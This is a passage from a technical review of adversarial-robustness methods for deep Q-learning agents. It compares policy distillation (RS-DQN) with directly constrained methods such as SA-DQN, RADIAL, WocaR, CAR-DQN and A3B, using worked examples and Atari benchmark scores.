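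When the teacher is unsure, q is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so the student learns nothing from the image. When the teacher is confident, q might be 0.99, and the gradient of −0.49 pushes the student to raise its output, which it can do only by memorising random details of the image. Lee and Chung prove that these details eventually outweigh the robust feature the student has learned, so its robustness on new images collapses. In their experiments, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well.

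Lee and Chung's evidence comes from synthetic data and image classification, not game-playing agents. RS-DQN's Q-network is undefended, so it has no robustness to transfer. But its labels resemble those of a very confident teacher, since the preferred action always gets a target probability of 1, even when another action's Q-value is almost as high. The student may memorise any frames on which it can't learn to choose that action robustly. This risk is perhaps smaller than for a classifier because the buffer keeps changing. With batches of 32 and one update per frame, training uses each stored transition only about 30 times on average.

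The warning sign would be that the student keeps getting more robust on frames from the buffer while becoming less robust on frames from new games. Choosing the version that scores best under attack in validation games would limit this loss of robustness. Softer labels on the frames that the student keeps getting wrong under attack might prevent it, and a larger student should have fewer such frames.

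### Differences that improve the student

A student that copies its teacher perfectly can't outperform it, so Rusu and colleagues' Q\*bert student, which outscored its teacher by 55%, must have departed from it in useful ways. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with equally sized networks, students trained on a small set of images were more accurate than their teachers. Adding more images made the students match their teachers' predictions more closely but reduced their accuracy.

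*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* examines agents that train in some situations and then face others. The main result is a bound on how far a group of N students, whose outputs are averaged, can fall short of the best policy in the new situations:

$$J^* - J_{\text{students}} \le C\left(A\kappa + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

The number κ measures how poorly the training situations cover the new ones, and A, B and C are constants. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and situations related by a symmetry, such as rotation. Students that start from different random weights learn nearly the same behaviour in training but make different errors elsewhere, so averaging the students cancels part of those errors.

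The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The arm's shoulder sat at a few fixed angles around the target in training and could be at any angle in the test:

| Training angles | Students averaged | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

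All of these students do equally well in training, so training returns don't show how differently they behave at new angles. More varied data helped more than a larger group did.

In a second test, the agent had to find its way through four rooms with varying layouts. The teacher's return was 0.92 on the training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Ten students did significantly better than the teacher on the new layouts after learning from games that the teacher had started from more varied positions. Collecting those games took only about 12% more steps than the teacher's own training.

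This suggests recording games from many different starting positions before distilling a robust student. Averaging ten students would require ten times the computation at every decision, and an improvement on new layouts doesn't imply any resistance to attacks. But that improvement does mean that low agreement with the teacher in new situations is not necessarily a fault.

### Measuring what the disagreements cost

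The agreement rate is the usual first measure, but it should come from the student's own games and it needs a baseline. If the teacher goes up in 90% of Freeway states, a student that always goes up agrees with it 90% of the time on those states without having learned anything about the traffic. For another comparison, Stanton and colleagues suggest training a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measuring how often it agrees with the first teacher. In their tests, such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being right.

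The result of Bastani and colleagues shows what to measure next. The points that a student loses per game, compared with its teacher, are

$$\text{decisions per game} \times \text{disagreement rate} \times \text{average value lost per disagreement}$$

Take a game with 500 decisions in which the teacher averages 20 points, and compare two students:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98% | 80% |
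| Disagreements per game | 10 | 100 |
| Near-ties, at 0.01 points each | 7 | 100 |
| Serious mistakes, at 5 points each | 3 | 0 |
| Average value lost per disagreement | 1.507 | 0.010 |
| Points lost per game | 15.07 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 4.93 | 19.00 |

Student A agrees with its teacher 98% of the time but scores only a quarter as many points, while Student B disagrees ten times as often and plays almost as well as the teacher. Training A more on typical states would barely help, but correcting three decisions per game would recover nearly all the lost points.

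The Q-network's own values give a quick estimate of how much the student loses by choosing a different action from its teacher, but they can be wrong, particularly for actions the Q-network ranks low. They may also be in the wrong units. Fischer and colleagues replaced every reward with its sign during training, so their Q-values measure discounted rewards of 1 or −1, not points. The save-and-restore test suggested earlier for checking the Q-network gives a more reliable answer if it starts from states where the networks disagree and compares the points earned after the teacher's action with those earned after the student's, averaged over several repeats if the game is random. If the student's action earns more points, the student made the better choice.

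Sampling disagreements is a much more efficient way to find serious mistakes than sampling states. About 60 of 200 random disagreements would contain a serious mistake, compared with only about one of 200 random states from student A's games.

The same measurement works when the student is under attack. For each harmful decision, you can record what the student would have chosen on the clean frame. If that choice was already wrong, the student needs to copy its teacher better. If only the choice under attack was wrong, it needs a stronger defence.

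## Constraining the Q-network directly, and how to choose

A student can disagree with its teacher only because they are separate networks. Since 2020, most work on robust Q-learning has used a single network and put the robustness constraint into the loss that trains its Q-values. That network learns from its own games, and its values can account for the chance that an attacker will fool the agent later. The best of these agents also score far higher under attack than RS-DQN's students did. However, the constraint may distort the values that bootstrapping passes from state to state.

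### The state-adversarial decision process

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a game in reinforcement learning: its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. Zhang and colleagues added an attacker to it. In their *state-adversarial* version, the attacker replaces each true state s with an observation from an allowed set B(s), such as all images within the perturbation radius. The agent chooses its action from that observation, but the reward and the next state still depend on s. For a fixed policy π, the return under the worst possible attacker satisfies

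$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Only the action probabilities depend on the false observation ŝ. In a small game, one can start from any guess for Ṽ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

Finding the best policy is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game of three states in a circle, where the agent can stay or move on to the next state. Moving earns a point in state 1, and staying earns a point in states 2 and 3. (The paper's list of transitions contradicts its own values, but this version matches them.) The attacker can show any state in place of any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns from each starting state are:

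| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To earn 100 from states 2 and 3 under attack, the agent must stay, whatever it observes. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing there, where a coin flip would earn 50. No policy is best from every state, so there is no optimal robust policy in this sense. This matters less if we know how likely games are to start in each state, because we can then rank policies by their average earnings. If all three states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin flip averages 50.

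Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker can cost a given policy:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

Here V is the return without an attack, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance D_TV is the most that the attack can change the probability of any set of actions. A policy whose choices barely change under attack therefore can't lose much return.

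The limit is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The limit is informative only if attacks shift the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For a DQN, the distance is 1 if the attack changes the action and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit shows only that an attacker who never changes an action does no harm. The result is still a good reason to penalise changes in the agent's choices, even though the guarantee it provides is weak.

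### The losses of SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR

SA-DQN adds such a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss. The penalty falls as the preferred action's lead under the worst attack grows, until that lead reaches a small constant. One can find the worst observation with PGD or by calculating proven bounds, much like the intervals described earlier. In Road Runner, the version with bounds scored 44,732 under attack, more than twice the PGD version's 20,402. The penalty protects the action the network itself prefers, even when that action is wrong.

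RADIAL, the method of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, penalises *overlap*, the amount by which another action's upper bound exceeds the preferred action's lower bound. It multiplies each overlap by the difference between the two Q-values, because confusing two similarly good actions does little harm. Suppose "up" is worth 1.22, "wait" 1.21 and "down" 0.22, and an attack can shift each value by up to 0.55. The overlap with "up" is then 1.09 for "wait" and only 0.10 for "down", but the penalty is 0.011 for "wait" and 0.10 for "down", because choosing "down" would lose much more value. RADIAL bounds only the advantage stream, as RS-DQN does for its student.

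WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), learns a worst-case value in addition to the ordinary Q-value. The ordinary Q-learning target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, while the worst-case value assumes the worst action an attacker could induce there. WocaR trains the agent to keep both values high. Suppose a short route runs along a cliff, where one wrong step ends the game, and a longer route doesn't. Ordinary Q-values favour the short route, while the worst-case values favour the long one. RS-DQN can't make this distinction, because its Q-network ignores attacks when valuing the cliff path and the student copies the result. This is probably the best argument for accounting for attacks when learning the values.

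### SA-DQN against the student method

Zhang and colleagues state that SA-DQN outperforms the student method in most environments. With proven bounds, SA-DQN scored higher under attack than RS-DQN's students in Pong, Bank Heist and Road Runner, but lower in Freeway (30.0 against 32.5). The students' scores come from Fischer and colleagues, who used a four-step attack, while Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN with 10 and 50 steps. This difference, if anything, favours the students.

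The undefended agents differ much more. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored 1,308 in Bank Heist, and Fischer and colleagues' scored 222. A student copying a Q-network that weak is unlikely to reach 1,200. Zhang and colleagues attribute SA-DQN's lead to training the agent directly instead of through two-step imitation. But the gap between the undefended agents could explain most of that lead, and RS-DQN trains its student and Q-network together, not in two steps.

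Their stronger objection is that the student method picks each label from a finite list of actions, so it is unclear how to use the method when the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. Zhang and colleagues adapted their penalty to two algorithms that handle such actions. For PPO, the penalty limits how far an attack can move the average action. For DDPG, which learns a Q-function and a separate policy, it limits the distance between the actions the policy takes with and without an attack.

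The benefit varied by task. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the strongest of five attacks cut a standard PPO agent's score from 5,271 to 884, but the robust agent's only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, the robust agent's score still fell from 3,523 to 1,403. In both algorithms the penalty applies to the policy, not the value estimates, which is close to RS-DQN's idea. The separation is less complete in DDPG because its value targets depend on the policy's actions.

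### When the ordinary best policy is also the robust one

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness and optimal play need not conflict. They assume that no change within the perturbation radius alters the best action:

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'\in\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(s)$$

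An agent that knows Q* takes the best action for the state it observes. Under this assumption, that is also the best action for the true state, so the attacker can't do any harm. The best policy for the unattacked game is therefore also the best one under attack. The assumption doesn't hold in the three-state example, where the attacker can swap states that require different actions.

Li and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where Q* jumps. They describe such states as very rare in complex tasks, but many other states can lie within ε of a rare one. For example, suppose each pixel of an 84 × 84 image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and "up" is the best action if the average brightness is above 0.5 and "down" is best otherwise. Exact ties have probability zero. But the average of the 7,056 pixels has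 a standard deviation of only 0.0034, and an attacker with ε = 1/255 can shift it by 0.0039, which is enough to change the best action in about three-quarters of the images.

Game frames are very different from random images, and the assumption is probably close to true in Atari games for perturbations of one grey level. It is much less plausible in Zhang and colleagues' example of a car that finds its position by GPS, where a small error can hide that the car is about to hit a wall.

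An ordinary DQN is also trained to approximate Q*, yet it is fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that keeps the *average* error small, which leaves room for attacks almost everywhere. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.01. The Q-function is exact except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide, where it is off by 1 and favours the wrong action. These intervals cover 0.5% of the states, so the average error is 0.005 and the agent plays almost perfectly when there is no attack. But the intervals are 0.02 apart, so the attacker can reach one from every state.

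A small *maximum* error rules this out. If no value is off by more than δ, the network can rank a wrong action first only where the best action leads by 2δ or less, so the attacker has to find a place within reach where the lead is that small.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the worst error within the radius. For transition i in the batch, this is

$$e_i=\max_{\hat s\in\mathbb{B}_\varepsilon(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|$$

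The target is the ordinary one, computed from the clean next state, and the network has to match it from every allowed observation of s. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors:

$$L=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

With λ = 1, errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 get weights of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.54. As λ approaches zero, only the largest error counts, and with an infinite λ the loss is a plain average.

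With interval bounds for the inner maximum, CAR-DQN scored 49,500 in Road Runner without an attack and 48,230 under 10-step PGD. Li and colleagues also trained agents with other versions of the loss:

| What training minimises | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on clean frames | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average of the worst errors (λ infinite) | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Weighted worst errors (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
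| Largest worst error only (λ = 0) | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the protection comes from using the worst observation within the radius, which SA-DQN and RADIAL do in different ways. Using only the largest error in the batch, as the theory about maximum error suggests, gave by far the lowest clean score, probably because it ignores 31 of the 32 transitions. A compromise worked best, and values of λ from 0.5 to 10 gave similar results.

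*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to methods that learn a policy directly. Its method, CAR-PPO, limits the largest difference between action distributions instead of the average difference. CAR-PPO works with continuous actions, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on simulated robots. The paper also replaced the assumption about the game with one about the attacker, who may only show the agent observations that have the same best action as the true state. This makes the theorem more general in theory, but a real attacker has no reason to respect the restriction.

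### High scores from inaccurate values

CAR-DQN's scores are good evidence that an agent can be robust without scoring lower in these games, but they aren't evidence that its Q-values are accurate. In Korkmaz's tests, described earlier, CAR-DQN did no better than the other robust agents. It lost more than a standard agent when it had to take its second-ranked action, and less when it had to take its lowest-ranked one.

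Korkmaz's theorem about reordered actions doesn't explain this, because CAR-DQN's loss has no penalty that encourages a bigger lead for the top action. The error e_i covers only the action the agent took, which is usually the one with the highest value, so the other actions' values get little training. But a standard DQN has the same gap in its data and did better on the test. Perhaps holding each value steady across the whole radius makes the rarely tried actions harder to tell apart, though nobody has tested this.

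Li and colleagues argue that robustness is compatible with optimal play, while Korkmaz argues that robust training conflicts with accurate values. Both can be right, because an agent's score depends only on the action it ranks first, so it can play optimally even if its values are inaccurate.

### Treating an attacked observation as a clue

Even a robust agent will sometimes be fooled. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, start from the fact that an attacked observation still contains information, because the true state must lie within the perturbation radius of it. Their agent assigns probabilities to the possible true states, called a *belief*, by asking which of them an attacker would have disguised in this way. In the better of their two versions, A3B, each candidate state s gets a score of

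$$z(s)=\frac{\text{KL}\big(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{\text{KL}\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}$$

where s_o is the observation and ν(s) is the attack that 50-step PGD finds from s. Suppose showing s_o would shift the agent's action probabilities by 1.8 in state s₁, where the strongest attack achieves 2.0, and by 0.5 in state s₂, where the strongest achieves 5.0. The scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 69% and 31%. State s₂ is less likely because an attacker there had a much more harmful option.

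The agent then estimates how much reward it stands to lose if the observation is false. In the DQN version, a separate network δ learns this loss, accumulated over time, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s_o, a) − λδ(s_o, a), with λ = 0.2. If "up" is worth 1.00 with an estimated loss of 0.30, and "wait" is worth 0.97 with a loss of 0.05, the agent waits. The Q-network keeps its own training loss, so this method also separates robustness from the values. Unlike RS-DQN's student, δ corrects the Q-network's choice instead of replacing it.

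The calculation can be difficult because it needs the reward the action would earn in each candidate state. This reward is easy to get from a known formula, but harder if the candidates are altered Atari frames, for which the game supplies no reward.

Belaire and colleagues list a PGD radius of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, for their tests. In Road Runner, three agents with clean scores of about 44,000 scored 42,645 (A3B), 24,300 (RADIAL) and 12,750 (WocaR) under attack. The same table gives CAR-DQN a slightly higher attacked score than A3B, 43,286, but they copied that figure from the 2024 paper, where the attack radius was 1/255 (they give it as 0.02 in their note). It therefore doesn't show how CAR-DQN would cope with a change of 25 grey levels. The figure is also for the PGD version of CAR-DQN, which is weaker under attack than the version with interval bounds.

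### Published scores and the nearest controlled comparison

Mismatches like this are common, and the agents differ before anyone adds a defence:

| Paper | Training frames | Undefended DQN in Bank Heist | PGD steps in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | 4 million | 222 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 million | 1,308 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | 6 million, then 4.5 million with the defence | 1,317 | 10 |

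Li and colleagues' agents also take a single frame as input, while Fischer and colleagues' take four. Even the same method can give different results when different groups train it. SA-DQN with proven bounds had a certified share of 47.5% in Road Runner when Zhang and colleagues trained it, and 81.9% when Li and colleagues did.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in the 2024 paper. Li and colleagues started all four direct methods from the same trained DQN, which Zhang and colleagues had released, and trained each for another 4.5 million frames on identical hardware. With proven bounds and a radius of 1/255, the Bank Heist results were:

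| Method | Clean score | Attacked score | Certified share | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1,236.0 | 1,232.2 | 99.1% | 27 hours |
| RADIAL | 1,341.8 | 1,341.8 | 98.2% | 12 hours |
| WocaR | 1,315.0 | 1,312.0 | 98.7% | 20 hours |
| CAR-DQN | 1,349.6 | 1,347.6 | 97.4% | 14 hours |

No method lost more than four points to the attack, and all four won every point in Pong. RADIAL and CAR-DQN scored too close together to rank, given standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced CAR-DQN. It uses a reproduction of WocaR because the official code prepares the games differently, so WocaR's figures may not be its best.

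The comparison doesn't include a distilled student, but adding one would be fairly easy. Someone could freeze the DQN that Zhang and colleagues released, copy its weights into a student, train the student with RS-DQN's interval loss for 4.5 million frames, and run the same tests. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the gap between RS-DQN and the direct methods is due to the methods themselves.

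### Choosing a method

The direct methods can also start from a trained Q-network, so having one isn't by itself a reason to distil it. A developer can copy the network, make the copy robust with CAR-DQN or RADIAL, and keep the original for its values. The copy then replaces the distilled student, but it still learns from rewards, which requires further play or stored transitions, whereas distillation needs only states and the teacher's choices.

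None of the pixel-level defences is an obvious choice if the main worry is natural changes to the image. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, ordinary agents coped better than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents even with compression artefacts. For attacks confined to a small radius, these are reasonable starting points:

| Situation | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
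| The teacher is fixed, and only its recorded choices are available | A distilled student | The direct methods need rewards and next states |
| Something else will use the Q-values | A student, plus a Q-network without a robustness constraint | Directly constrained networks misjudged their lower-ranked actions; the unconstrained one still needs checking |
| Each decision needs a proof | Interval bounds, with either approach | SA-DQN certified every decision in Pong and Freeway; for RS-DQN there are only average radii |
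| Actions are continuous | The PPO or DDPG version of Zhang and colleagues' method, or CAR-PPO | RS-DQN needs a finite list of actions to rank |
| The budget allows training only one network | RADIAL or CAR-DQN | They were the fastest of the four direct methods, and CAR-DQN needs no more memory than ordinary training |
| The attacked score matters most | CAR-DQN with interval bounds | It scored 48,230 in Road Runner; A2PD's students did better in Bank Heist, but with a different teacher and no certification |
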